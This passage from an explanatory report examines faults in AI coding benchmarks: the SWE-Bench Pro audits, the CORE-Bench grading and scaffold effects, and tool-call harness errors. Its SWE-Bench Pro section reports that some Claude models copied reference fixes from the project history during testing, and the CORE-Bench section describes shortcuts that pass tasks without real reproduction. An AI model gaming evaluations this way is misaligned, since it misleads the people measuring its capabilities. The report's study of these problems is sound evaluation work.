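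Agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did the first review. They worked in each task's environment, where they could run the tests and study the surrounding code, which helps to separate underspecified tasks from those whose missing details are in the project's code. The agents examined each task several times, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. In this review, 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, were judged broken.

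In the second review, five experienced engineers judged each task from its instructions, tests and reference solution before seeing the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% is between the two figures.

The engineers saw only tasks that the filter had already flagged, which may have made them more likely to find faults. "Not broken" was not the most common human label for any of the 286 tasks, while the agents and the researcher cleared 86 of them. When the agent review assigned a type of fault, the engineers' labels overlapped with it in 74% of cases. Neither group read the other 445 tasks, so both counts omit any broken tasks that the filter missed.

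OpenAI sorted the faults into four types:

- Overly strict tests enforce details of the code that the instructions do not state. OpenAI had called these narrow tests in February.
- Underspecified prompts leave out a requirement that the hidden tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer. OpenAI had called this problem wide tests.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass.
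- Misleading prompts point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from OpenLibrary, a project to catalogue books online, whose description called for a single space while the hidden test expected two. An agent that followed the description would fail.

### How a model scored 80.3%

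OpenAI itself notes that the best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. No agent could have scored above about 70% if about 30% of the tasks were impossible.

This is partly because "broken" covers tasks that are too easy to pass as well as tasks that are too hard. The engineers named low coverage, which makes a task too easy, as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent review did so for 4.1%. Without those tasks, the share whose main fault works against a correct solution is 24.7% by the engineers' count and 23.3% by the agents' count. That would put the highest achievable score at roughly 75% to 77%.

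A score of 80.3% is still too high even if the model passes every task outside the faulty group. If it passed 90% of them, which is generous, it would also need to pass about half of the tasks with strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions. Some of those passes must be legitimate and due to luck, since a strict test accepts any solution that happens to match the original. In others, the model may have remembered the solution, as on SWE-bench Verified.

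Some agents also found the answer during the test. Scale AI designed SWE-Bench Pro to resist memorisation, but its containers included each project's complete history, including the later commit that contained the reference solution. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports a May 2026 review of this problem by Datacurve, a start-up with a competing benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 searched the history and copied the merged fix in more than 12% of the attempts that Datacurve reviewed. This accounted for about 18% of the passes by Opus 4.7 and 25% of those by Opus 4.6. The rate for Google's Gemini models was about 1%, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did it. Epoch AI avoids the problem on SWE-bench Verified by deleting the later history from each container and blocking network access.

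An agent that looks up a fix might still have been able to write it. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, tested this in June, according to the software company blog Hyrax (2026). Cursor judged that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-Bench Pro used a fix that the agent had retrieved from the project's history or the web. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The retrieved fixes account for about 55 of the original 87 points, but the score fell by only 14, so the model could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks without the answer. The lower score is just below the ceiling of 75% to 77%. However, Hyrax's account is second-hand, and the restrictions may have cut the agent off from ordinary documentation as well as from answers.

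The rise from 23.3% to 80.3% also reflects both better models and a different scaffold. Scale AI measured the 23.3% with one standard scaffold for all models. Wombatech, a site that collects SWE-Bench Pro results, attributes the 80.3% to Claude Fable 5 running on Anthropic's own scaffold. It lists 59.1%, by GPT-5.4, as the best result on Scale AI's standard leaderboard in June. That is well under the ceiling, so the standard leaderboard had no score above the ceiling to explain.

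### Three audits compared

An independent critic found such faults before OpenAI did. In February, a day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, the critic argued that it was worse than SWE-bench Verified, based on an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks done with Claude's help. The most common fault in that sample was lenient tests. For example, one task from the forum software NodeBB required that users be able to register with an invitation token and no email address, but the tests always supplied an email address, so they never checked this. Another task's tests would fail an agent that got the logic right. The task came from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, whose developers had written an "is not one of" check that behaved like "is one of". They later corrected it, but SWE-Bench Pro took its tests from the earlier version.

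The critic's emphasis on lenient tests fits the way each audit chose its tasks. OpenAI's filter relied partly on failed attempts, which seldom expose a lenient test, so its figures of 4.1% and 9.4% for low coverage are probably underestimates. Later reviewers came closer than the critic to OpenAI's figure for unfair failures. Another user later went through the full set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or narrow tests.

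Datacurve audited individual attempts rather than tasks. It drew 30 tasks at random from SWE-Bench Pro and 30 from its own benchmark, DeepSWE, and ran ten model configurations three times on each. A language model judged whether each attempt had solved the problem. On SWE-Bench Pro, the grader had rejected correct work 24% of the time and accepted wrong work 8.5% of the time. In one case the tests imported a private helper function that existed only in the original developer's version, the same fault as in pylint-4551.

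| Audit of SWE-Bench Pro | What it examined | Who judged | Unfair failures | Undeserved passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agent review | 286 flagged tasks of 731 | Agents and a researcher | 23.3% of all tasks | 4.1% of all tasks |
| OpenAI, engineers | The same 286 tasks | Five engineers per task | 24.7% of all tasks | 9.4% of all tasks |
| Datacurve, in VentureBeat | 900 attempts at 30 tasks | A language model | 24% of attempts | 8.5% of attempts |

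The OpenAI figures in the last two columns are approximate because OpenAI sorted each task by its main fault, and many tasks had more than one. The similarity between Datacurve's 24% of attempts and OpenAI's figure of about 24% of tasks is also partly a coincidence. VentureBeat describes Datacurve's two error rates as adding up to wrong verdicts on about a third of all attempts, which means that 24% of all attempts were correct but failed. A strict test can wrongly fail an attempt only when the agent has solved the problem. If the agents had written correct solutions to 70% of the tasks, about 34% of tasks would have needed unfair tests to produce Datacurve's figure, appreciably more than OpenAI counted.

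The sample is too small to settle the difference. Whether a grader is unfair depends mostly on the task, so 900 attempts at 30 tasks give little more information about unfairness than 30 observations would, and the 24% could be off by 15 points in either direction. Still, Datacurve's two rates imply that the ten configurations' scores on SWE-Bench Pro were on average about 15 points too low, even after undeserved passes offset some of the loss.

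Datacurve also found that SWE-Bench Pro's instruction not to modify any of the tests may have held agents back. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 wrote and ran their own tests in over 80% of attempts on DeepSWE, but in only 28% and 18% of attempts on SWE-Bench Pro. Agents may have read the ban on changing tests as a ban on adding them. Datacurve did not run SWE-Bench Pro without the instruction, so its effect on scores is unknown.

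### Who stood to gain

Every organisation that published an audit of SWE-Bench Pro had a stake in the result. OpenAI withdrew its support when its models were behind. Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* gives 80.3% for the Anthropic model and 58.6% for GPT-5.5. But OpenAI had to disown its own recommendation, and in February it had published faults in a benchmark it had curated itself. It also describes its method in detail, and the critic had reached a similar verdict five months earlier, when OpenAI was promoting the benchmark. These reasons to believe the finding outweigh the doubts raised by OpenAI's motives, although the exact percentage depends on OpenAI's own filter and reviewers.

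Datacurve's claim calls for more caution because its comparison favoured DeepSWE, the product it was launching. Its judge found a false-rejection rate of 1.1% and a false-acceptance rate of 0.3% on DeepSWE. VentureBeat notes that the company has commercial interests but published the tasks, the harness and every agent's transcript, so outsiders can check the claim. Scale AI is not neutral either, since it sells evaluation services to the laboratories whose models it ranks.

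Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published a third competing benchmark in June. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Introducing FrontierCode* that the benchmark's false positive rate is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, but elsewhere in the announcement they apply the 81% to false positives and false negatives together, compared with other leading benchmarks generally. The figure is best taken as a company's estimate of its own product.

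### The benchmark swap and the new order

In mid-June, before OpenAI's second audit, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and ranks AI models, removed a hard subset of SWE-Bench Pro from its Coding Agent Index and added DeepSWE. The index averages several benchmarks. According to The Decoder, the firm's stated reason was that agents copied solutions from project histories, so its complaint was about false passes. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that the firm made the same substitution in its broader Intelligence Index.

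In May, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 66 points, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 65 and Cursor's Composer 2.5 at 62, Tech Jacks Solutions reported at the time. The order was different after the swap. Codex with GPT-5.5 had 76 points, one point behind Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with Claude Fable 5, and ahead of Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, which had 73.

GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on the SWE-Bench Pro subset and 64 to 84 on the other tests. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* gives the three benchmarks in the current index equal weight. If the earlier version did too, an 11-point rise in the average requires a 33-point rise in the benchmark that was replaced, from 31 to 64. That is the low end of the range for the other tests, so the substitution alone would explain the whole improvement.

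It is harder to say how much of the 33 points was a false deficit. Copying by Claude explains some of GPT-5.5's disadvantage, but probably not all. Tech Jacks Solutions lists a reported score of 47% for Opus 4.7 on the hard subset. If 18% of those passes were copies, as in Datacurve's sample, and the model would have failed all of them without copying, it would still have scored about 39%, well ahead of GPT-5.5's 31%. Unfair tests may have lowered GPT-5.5's score more than Claude's. The new tasks are also different. DeepSWE's reference solutions add 668 lines of code on average, compared with 120 in SWE-Bench Pro, and its prompts are less than half as long. Artificial Analysis replaced the tasks instead of repairing them, so the new ranking is not a corrected version of the old one. OpenAI published no scores on a repaired set in either of its audits.

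DeepSWE avoids the main faults the audits found. Epoch AI describes 113 tasks, written from scratch for 91 active open-source projects and never merged into them. It says hand-written graders check what the program does, not how the code is arranged. Agents work without internet access. An agent that runs out of time or overflows its context window fails, but the published scores exclude errors by the model's provider or the computing set-up. On Datacurve's leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 70% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 54%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE. SWE-Bench Pro may have overstated its ability, or the longer tasks may have been too hard for it.

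In Datacurve's set-up, all models edit files through a command line instead of the editing tools that their developers trained them to use, which Datacurve admits may keep some of them from performing at their best. *Auditing DeepSWE*, an outside review from shortly after the launch, checked whether one of the 113 tasks was original, as claimed, and found that it was. It also discusses a reference solution that fails its own grader. According to the review, nobody had run that solution against its test.

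By October 2026 Artificial Analysis had in turn replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode. To build FrontierCode, Lu and colleagues recruited project maintainers, who spent more than 40 hours on each task. To guard against unfair failures, a task's author writes a valid solution that differs from the reference and checks that it passes. On some tasks a language model adjusts the tests to fit the names in the agent's code, which would directly address the fault in pylint-4551.

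FrontierCode deliberately brings back some strictness by also grading whether a maintainer would accept the code. One task asks the agent to route every warning message through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the remaining lines separately. The user would see the same text, but the solution fails a blocking check and scores zero because it would break if someone later changed where the function sends its output. The same model had the best score on the benchmark's 50 hardest tasks at release, 13.4%. Scores like this count some working programs as failures, so they measure how often agents satisfy a maintainer and underestimate how often they write correct code.

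## CORE-Bench, where one model's score rose from 42% to 95%

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a scientific paper from the paper's own code and data. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% within about a week, although the model had not changed. A different scaffold raised the score to 78%, and corrections to the grading raised it to 95%. The maintainers published the score after each step.

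### Running somebody else's code

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) draws on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine from CodeOcean, a website where researchers publish code and data together with the software needed to run them. It includes only papers whose code is in Python or R, finishes in under 45 minutes and gives similar results on every run. The test set covers 45 of the papers, with one task for each. At the hardest of three levels, CORE-Bench Hard, the agent receives the code, the data and a README file with instructions. It has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the output, such as a model's accuracy on test data or the label of a line in a chart. Each task has one to eight questions, and one wrong answer fails the task.

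Some programs give a slightly different result each time, often because they use random numbers. Siegel and colleagues therefore ran every paper's code three times and calculated a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of a further run 95% of the time. The grader accepts any answer within that range.

In 2024 the best agent passed 21% of the hard tasks. It combined GPT-4o with CORE-Agent, a scaffold that the team had adapted from the general-purpose AutoGPT by adding hints and an answer-format check. GPT-4o passed only 7% with AutoGPT itself, so the score already depended heavily on the scaffold.

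### From 42% to 78% with a new scaffold

The 42% came from a Princeton University project that runs many models on the same benchmarks under the same conditions. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) explains that the project ran CORE-Bench both with CORE-Agent and with a general-purpose scaffold of its own. Opus 4.5 scored only 33% with the general-purpose scaffold.

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then ran Opus 4.5 in the company's Claude Code, and it passed 35 of the 45 tasks instead of 19. The maintainers spent three days checking his results before Kapoor (2025) announced them in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The tasks and the grader had not yet changed, so the 36-point gain came from the change of scaffold, apart from chance variation between single runs.

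The 42% score was correct for Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, but it was a poor estimate of what the model could do. The project had used the same scaffold for every model to make comparisons fair, assuming that the choice of scaffold would affect them all about equally. *CORE-Bench Hard*, the benchmark's leaderboard, shows that the effect differed between models.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change in tasks passed |
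|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | −4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +16 |

All these scores come from the original grader. Opus 4.1 scored lower in Claude Code than with CORE-Agent, but the evidence that it does worse there is thin. The CORE-Agent column gives the better of two settings for how much the model may reason before it acts, and at the other setting Opus 4.1 also scored 42%, the same as in Claude Code. Each score also comes from a single run, so a four-task difference may mean little, though a 16-task difference is hard to explain by luck.

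Kapoor suggests the score may have jumped because Anthropic tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or because CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, hinder stronger ones.

Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found much smaller gaps between scaffolds. They ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. A given model's pass rate differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, and only the largest gap was clearly distinguishable from zero. The CORE-Bench gap may be larger partly because that comparison set a research team's scaffold against the model developer's own product, while Vats and Golev compared three general-purpose scaffolds.

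The same study also found that one scaffold could use up to 40 times as many tokens as another for each task solved. With a generous token budget, this difference mainly affects cost. A tight budget would cut off the less efficient scaffold first and probably widen the gap in pass rates.

### From 78% to 95% with corrected grading

Carlini had also noticed that the grader was rejecting correct answers. The maintainers checked Opus 4.5's work by hand, regraded eight tasks as correct and removed a ninth.

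Some of the faults came from the prediction interval. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, give the calculation as code. In ordinary notation it is

interval = m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where m is the average of the runs, s is their standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary) and n is the number of runs. The factor t allows for the small number of runs and is about 4.30 when there are three. The interval then extends about 4.97 standard deviations on either side of the average.

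Suppose three runs of a program give accuracies of 84.2%, 84.6% and 85.0%. The average is 84.6% and the standard deviation is 0.4 percentage points, so the grader accepts a generous range, from about 82.6% to 86.6%.

Now suppose the program adds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately, so the order of the additions can change the last digit. Adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6, while adding 0.1 and 0.2 first gives 0.6000000000000001. If the maintainers' three runs all give 0.6, the standard deviation is zero and the interval contains only 0.6. An agent that installs a newer version of a library that adds the numbers in the other order fails the task because its answer is off by less than one part in a thousand trillion.

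Only 17 of the benchmark's 181 questions had answers that varied between runs. The interval was meant to make the grader lenient on those questions, but it required an exact match on numerical questions with stable answers. A single wrong answer fails a task, so an agent could fail by missing one exact match even if all its other answers were correct.

Nadgir and colleagues later changed the grader to accept answers very close to either end of the interval. With the standard tolerance they used, answers between about 0.599994 and 0.600006 now pass when the expected answer is 0.6. A substantially different result would still fail.

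Rounding caused a similar problem. In one task, the same accuracy appears unrounded in a text file and rounded in a figure. The maintainers had taken the correct answer from the figure, so an agent that reported the unrounded number failed. The new grader accepts both.

Other questions had more than one valid answer. One asks for the p-value of a comparison between groups, but the paper's output contains three. Another asks for the colour of the line with the highest peak for a certain measure, but that line appears in two charts in different colours. The revised grader accepts any of the valid answers.

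The removed task needed a dataset from a web address that no longer worked. The task was possible when Siegel and colleagues reproduced the paper, but it later became impossible even though nobody had edited it.

### Why the counts do not quite fit

The leaderboard gives Opus 4.5 a score of 95.5%, or 42 out of 44. Kapoor also reports two remaining failures, one from conflicts between software packages and one from picking out the wrong results. But the model had originally passed 35 tasks and failed 10, so if the maintainers turned eight failures into passes and removed a ninth, only one failure should remain, for a score of 43 out of 44, or 97.7%.

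The figures fit if the removed task had originally counted as a pass. Removing it leaves 34 passes, and the eight regraded tasks bring the total to 42. An agent can sometimes pass a task that nobody can reproduce by finding an answer in files that came with the code. The figures also fit if one of the eight regraded tasks had already counted as a pass. A third possibility is that the removed task stayed in the total, which would give 43 out of 45. But that rounds to 95.6%, and one of the two remaining failures would then be the task with the missing dataset, contrary to Kapoor's description.

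Kapoor promised to publish the individual fixes. Nadgir and colleagues sort the benchmark's faults by type and describe several in detail, but they do not identify the eight tasks from December, so their account cannot resolve the discrepancy. The difference is one task, or about two points, and Opus 4.5 scores close to the maximum either way.

### Why the faults stayed hidden for a year

The graders had rejected correct answers since 2024, but that year's agents seldom produced any. Siegel and colleagues found that the agents kept trying to install the same library until they hit a spending limit of $4 per task. Raising the limit to $10 increased GPT-4o's score only from 26% to 31% in a trial on the 45 papers outside the test set.

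Suppose eight of the 45 tasks have graders that reject every correct answer. An agent able to solve a fifth of the tasks would lose fewer than two correct answers to these graders, out of about 38 recorded failures. Only about one in 23 of those failures would be false, so someone reading them might reasonably conclude that the agent was just weak. An agent able to solve 95% of the tasks would lose seven or eight correct answers, out of about ten recorded failures. Most of its failures would be false, and anyone who read the ten transcripts would notice.

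Stronger agents also work in ways the test's designers did not expect. Kapoor says Opus 4.5 often used a technique that was correct but slightly different from the one the team had in mind, and the automatic grader marked it wrong. He concludes that automatic grading was adequate up to a score of about 80%, but that people needed to check the last 20%.

A program's output can also vary even if three runs agree. In one task, the maintainers got the same answer three times and treated it as fixed. When several agents later failed without any visible mistake, the maintainers ran the code twice more and got a different answer. If a program gives its usual answer 80% of the time and one other answer the rest of the time, three runs will agree about half the time.

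### Shortcuts in the tasks that agents passed

In December the maintainers had looked for faults in the tasks that Opus 4.5 failed. Nadgir and colleagues also examined successful attempts. They used a language-model tool called Docent to search the agents' logs for suspicious steps, then read every failed or flagged attempt themselves.

They found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks. Seven had grading faults, four were impossible, three had unclear or mistaken questions, and one asked for the highest value on a chart's axis but had the lowest stored as the correct answer. They also found 20 tasks where an agent could get the answer without reproducing the paper. Four tasks had both problems, so 31 of the 45 had at least one.

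In one of these shortcuts, an agent could work out the label of the blue line in a chart without running the analysis, because Matplotlib, the software that drew the chart, assigns colours to lines in a standard order. Another task asked for a number that an agent could get by counting rows in a data file supplied with the code. Nadgir and colleagues did not count it as a fault when an agent ran only the part of the code that produced the requested result, and they left those tasks alone.

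So the 95% may include some passes that Opus 4.5 got without reproducing the paper. Nadgir and colleagues do not report how many of its December passes used a shortcut, but their repaired benchmark, CORE-Bench v1.1, gives indirect evidence. They removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added 10, for a total of 39. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code passed 35 of them, or 89.7%, so its score did not fall much after the shortcuts were closed. With so few tasks, the margin of error runs from 76% to 96%, which is compatible with the earlier score.

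A new time limit may have held the score down. CORE-Agent had five hours per task, but Claude Code had 45 minutes on v1.1. The benchmark admits papers whose code takes almost 45 minutes to run, which can leave little time for installing software and fixing errors. Claude Code failed seven tasks in total across Opus 4.5 and the later Opus 4.6, five of them because of timeouts. In one, Opus 4.6 hit a crash because the path to its working folder was too long for the paper's software. It fixed the problem and calculated the right answer, but time ran out before the harness collected it.

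### The scaffold gap moves to another model

On the repaired benchmark, Opus 4.5 scored 82% with CORE-Agent, 8 points below its score with Claude Code. The gap had been 36 points in December. Grading may explain part of the change, because the maintainers had regraded only the Claude Code run, and the old grader probably rejected some of CORE-Agent's correct answers too. It can't explain all of the change, because even if CORE-Agent had also solved all eight regraded tasks and received no credit for any, its corrected score would have been only 27 out of 44, or 61%. The new tasks and the longer time allowance may explain some of the rest.

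With Opus 4.6, CORE-Agent passed all 39 tasks, the best result of any combination. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, it passed 51%, while the same model at the same reasoning setting passed 95% in OpenAI's Codex. The perfect score from Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models, weakens Kapoor's suggestion that CORE-Agent's instructions hold back stronger models. The results fit better with the idea that a model works best in a scaffold its own developer built, though Opus 4.6 is an exception.

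Nadgir and colleagues found from run logs that the scaffolds led models to work differently. Opus 4.5 took its answer from an image of a chart in 62% of CORE-Agent runs but only 3% of Claude Code runs, where it more often read the numbers from text. Answers read from charts were right 93% of the time when the original paper's code had run cleanly, but only 47% of the time when the agent had abandoned that code and fallen back on a chart.

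CORE-Agent was also more likely to rewrite a paper's code instead of repairing it. Across all scaffolds, repairs succeeded 95% of the time and rewrites 68%. An agent may turn to a rewrite because the task is already going badly, so the figures don't prove that rewriting causes failure. The gap was about the same on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both approaches, though, so it can't be explained by rewrites happening only on harder tasks.

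Some of CORE-Agent's failures may have causes other than the scaffold. In one GPT-5.4 run, the links to the task's data pointed to a folder that did not exist, so the agent found no input files. It searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. Opus 4.6 found broken links in the same task, replaced them and passed. Nadgir and colleagues do not say how many runs had broken links.

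Scores can differ between versions of the same scaffold, so its name alone does not fully identify the test. GPT-5.1 scored about 40% higher with an earlier version of Codex than with a later one. With the later version, it ran about two thirds as many commands and wrote a quarter as much text. Nadgir and colleagues used the earlier version for their main results.

### Papers from other fields

A high score on 45 public tasks could reflect scaffolds that developers had adjusted to those tasks. To check, Nadgir and colleagues built a second set of tasks, CORE-Bench OOD (for "out of distribution"), mostly from physics, engineering and economics. Twelve configurations of Codex with OpenAI models scored between 84% and 100%, so the ability carried over to other fields.

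The scores are probably somewhat too high. The team started with 30 candidate tasks and had 24 after a first round of checks. It then read the failures of 12 Codex runs, found more errors and removed another five tasks. An agent that passed 16 of the final 19 tasks scored 84%, but it would have scored 67% on the set of 24 if it had failed all five removed tasks. Because the second round covered only failures, it could only raise the scores. The candidate tasks also date from the same time as the original benchmark, so the papers weren't new.

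All of these papers had already passed a reproducibility test. *CORE-Bench* took them from CodeOcean because papers there are easy to reproduce, which made it practical to check 90 of them. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises this as a clear selection bias and notes that only 28 of the papers are from social science.

Nadgir and colleagues addressed part of this objection in a small experiment with 20 machine learning and social science papers, which they did not limit to papers known to be reproducible. Five of the researchers each tried to reproduce one result from each of ten papers, half with GPT-5.4 in Codex and half without AI. The attempts without AI took about 2.1 times as long, and five of those 25 hit the three-hour limit, while none of the attempts with the agent did. The agent needed no human help in 19 of its 25 sessions. For 18 of the 20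 papers, at least one attempt matched the published figure.

The participants co-wrote the study and knew when they were using the agent, which could have affected how hard they worked. The machine learning papers had all won awards, so their code may be better documented than most. The experiment measured people working with an agent, so it produced no success rate to compare with the 95%.

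## Malformed tool calls, stalled commands and other harness errors

Claude Opus 4.5 gained 36 points on CORE-Bench when it moved to a different scaffold. Much of a scaffold's work is passing the model's requests to tools and returning the results, though the software that hosts the model does part of this too. An agent may need a hundred such exchanges to finish one task, and when they break down, the harness usually records a zero, just as it does for a wrong answer.

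### How one tool call can fail

When an agent searches a set of files, for example, the tool call goes through six steps:

1. The hosting software combines the conversation so far and the list of available tools into one long text, following a recipe known as the chat template. If the layout differs from the one the model saw in training, the model may reply in plain prose and never call the tool.
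2. The model writes the call between special markers. It may leave out a marker or name a tool that the scaffold does not have.
3. A parser, a small program that looks for the markers, extracts the name and the inputs. If it is too strict, it throws away a usable call.
4. The software checks the call against the tool's schema, which lists the inputs that the tool accepts and the type of each. A call with a word where the schema requires a number goes no further.
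5. The tool runs. It may hang, or its container may crash, as happened on Terminal-Bench.
6. The scaffold adds the result to the conversation. A mistake in how it stores an old call can disturb every later step.

Some of these errors only waste a turn. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) describes a scaffold that lets the model try again after a malformed call, an unknown tool name or a command that ran too long. The run ends after ten retries, or when the agent exceeds its step limit or overflows the context window. Each wasted turn also brings the run closer to ending, because it uses up a step and adds text to the context.

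A missing tool call can do more damage than a malformed one. Many scaffolds treat a reply without a tool call as the end of the task, so they stop the run and submit whatever exists for grading, which early in a task is an empty answer.

### Kimi K2 on two hosts

Kimi K2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so anyone can download and run it, and many companies sell access to their own copies. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) describes performance as inconsistent across these hosts and hard for customers to check, so Moonshot published a test. According to EvalScope, a toolkit that includes a version of it, the test sends a fixed set of conversations to a host and compares the replies with those of Moonshot's own service. It records whether the model called a tool and what the call contained.

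A developer ran the test on a copy of Kimi K2 hosted with vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* gives the results for about 4,000 requests.

| | Moonshot's service | vLLM at first | vLLM after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Calls that failed the schema check | 0 | 30 | 318 |
| Valid calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |

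The developer applied the chat template outside vLLM and sent the resulting text straight to the model. Most of the failures disappeared, so the fault had to be in the way vLLM used the template. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only the settings that the template's code names explicitly. The template did not name the setting that adds the marker for the start of the assistant's turn, so vLLM dropped it without an error message. The model received a conversation that ended after the user's message, and it continued the text.

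Two smaller faults remained. When an earlier turn contained a tool call and no other text, vLLM stored the empty text as a list, and the template printed the list into the conversation, including its brackets. The parser was also too strict, discarding any call whose label lacked a full stop. Kimi K2 is supposed to label a call to a search tool "functions.search:2", but it sometimes wrote "search:2" when the conversation already contained labels from other systems. Moonshot's service avoids this by renaming old labels before passing them to the model.

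After Moonshot's engineers corrected the template, the number of valid calls rose more than fourfold. (The article's text gives 971 valid calls, but its table gives 1,007.) Nearly all of the original loss came from calls that the model never made. Before the fix, 30 of its 248 calls (12%) were malformed, compared with 24% afterward, so the broken set-up would have looked better to a tester who checked only the error rate per call.

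Kimi K2 itself caused some of the remaining errors. It sometimes called a tool that the current request did not offer, such as an image generator from earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the "Enforcer", which restricts the model's output to the tools on offer. The service's perfect record is therefore due to both the model and the Enforcer. A benchmark run through Moonshot's service would hide this weakness, while one run on the original vLLM set-up would have made the model look much worse at calling tools than it is.

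The test grades single replies, so it does not show how many tasks an agent would fail because of bad calls. If 24% of calls failed independently of one another, an agent that made ten calls would finish without a failed call only about 6% of the time. The number of tasks it lost would then depend on how well it recovered, which it can do only if the software detects the failure. In *Moonshotai/kimi-k2-instruct-0905 errors with tool calls*, a thread on the hosting company Groq's forum, a user posted a call that began with a doubled marker and the Spanish word for "function". A Groq employee replied that the company had made its parser better at detecting failed calls, so that customers' software would get an error message and could retry the request.

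Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports widespread differences between outside hosts and its own service. Moonshot says many of the odd benchmark scores that users reported came from wrong sampling settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words. Moonshot competes with these hosts, so it has an interest in publicising their faults. In *Tool Calling Specification Violation on Moonshot API*, a developer of the coding tool Kilocode complains that Moonshot's own service rejects any tool with a true-or-false input, although the specification allows such inputs.

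### gpt-oss and its missing editing tool

The gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released in August 2025, show how such differences affect benchmark scores. Artificial Analysis ran the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, 32 times per host on a mathematics competition that requires no tools. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports a median score of 93.3% at several hosts, 80.0% at Microsoft Azure and 36.7% at CompactifAI, which sells compressed versions of models. Azure was using an old version of vLLM that ignored the request for high reasoning effort and ran everything at medium. After Microsoft updated it, Azure also reached 93.3%. Durner tested the smaller gpt-oss-20b on security tasks and sometimes found gaps of 10 points or more between two combinations of hardware and hosting software.

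Mavrin looked at a larger gap, on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had published a score of 62.4% for gpt-oss-120b, but the model scored 26% on the benchmark's public leaderboard, which uses a different scaffold. In the leaderboard's logs, Mavrin found that the model had called a tool named apply_patch 860 times, although the scaffold had no such tool. Mavrin recognised it as an editing tool from OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI had evidently trained the model to use it, and the model kept calling it even when it was unavailable.

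To find other tools of this kind, Mavrin gave the smaller model hundreds of prompts with no tools defined and recorded which ones it tried to call. He then wrote a scaffold that supplied those tools and used Harmony, the message format OpenAI trained the models on, without converting it to a more common format. With this scaffold, gpt-oss-20b scored 60.4% at high reasoning effort and 53.3% at medium, compared with OpenAI's 60.7% and 53.2%.

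Mavrin assumes that gpt-oss-20b would have scored no higher on the leaderboard than the larger gpt-oss-120b, which scored 26%. If so, more than half of gpt-oss-20b's passes depended on the right tools and format. He changed both at once, so the results do not separate their effects. He also did not rerun gpt-oss-120b, though he attributes its 36-point gap to the same cause. At high effort, he repeated runs that overflowed the context window until they finished, which may have raised that score. He mentions no such repeats at medium effort, so the match there is better evidence.

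Early judgements of gpt-oss may have suffered from the same problem. A week after its release, Kapoor wrote in a post collected on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Insights* page that gpt-oss underperformed even on benchmarks that need only basic tool calls. It scored 11% on CORE-Bench, while the older DeepSeek V3 scored 18%. The low score could reflect the model's ability or a mismatch of tools or formats, and readers can't tell which from a leaderboard.

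OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* describes one way hosts can get the format wrong. A gpt-oss model can call tools in the middle of its reasoning and needs that reasoning returned along with the tool's result, but hosts had no agreed way to return it. OpenAI's test for hosts requires zero invalid requests and a pass rate above 90% on two measures: how often at least one of several attempts succeeds, and how often all of them do. OpenAI describes the test as a quick check for major faults that does not guarantee accuracy.

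OpenAI's published scores may themselves be slightly low. Fireworks AI, a hosting company, fixed a fault in the handling of Harmony, reran several tool-calling benchmarks and concluded that OpenAI had under-reported its scores by 5% to 10%. The company was advertising its own service, and it concedes that differences in test set-up could also explain the gap.

### A study of 112 security bugs

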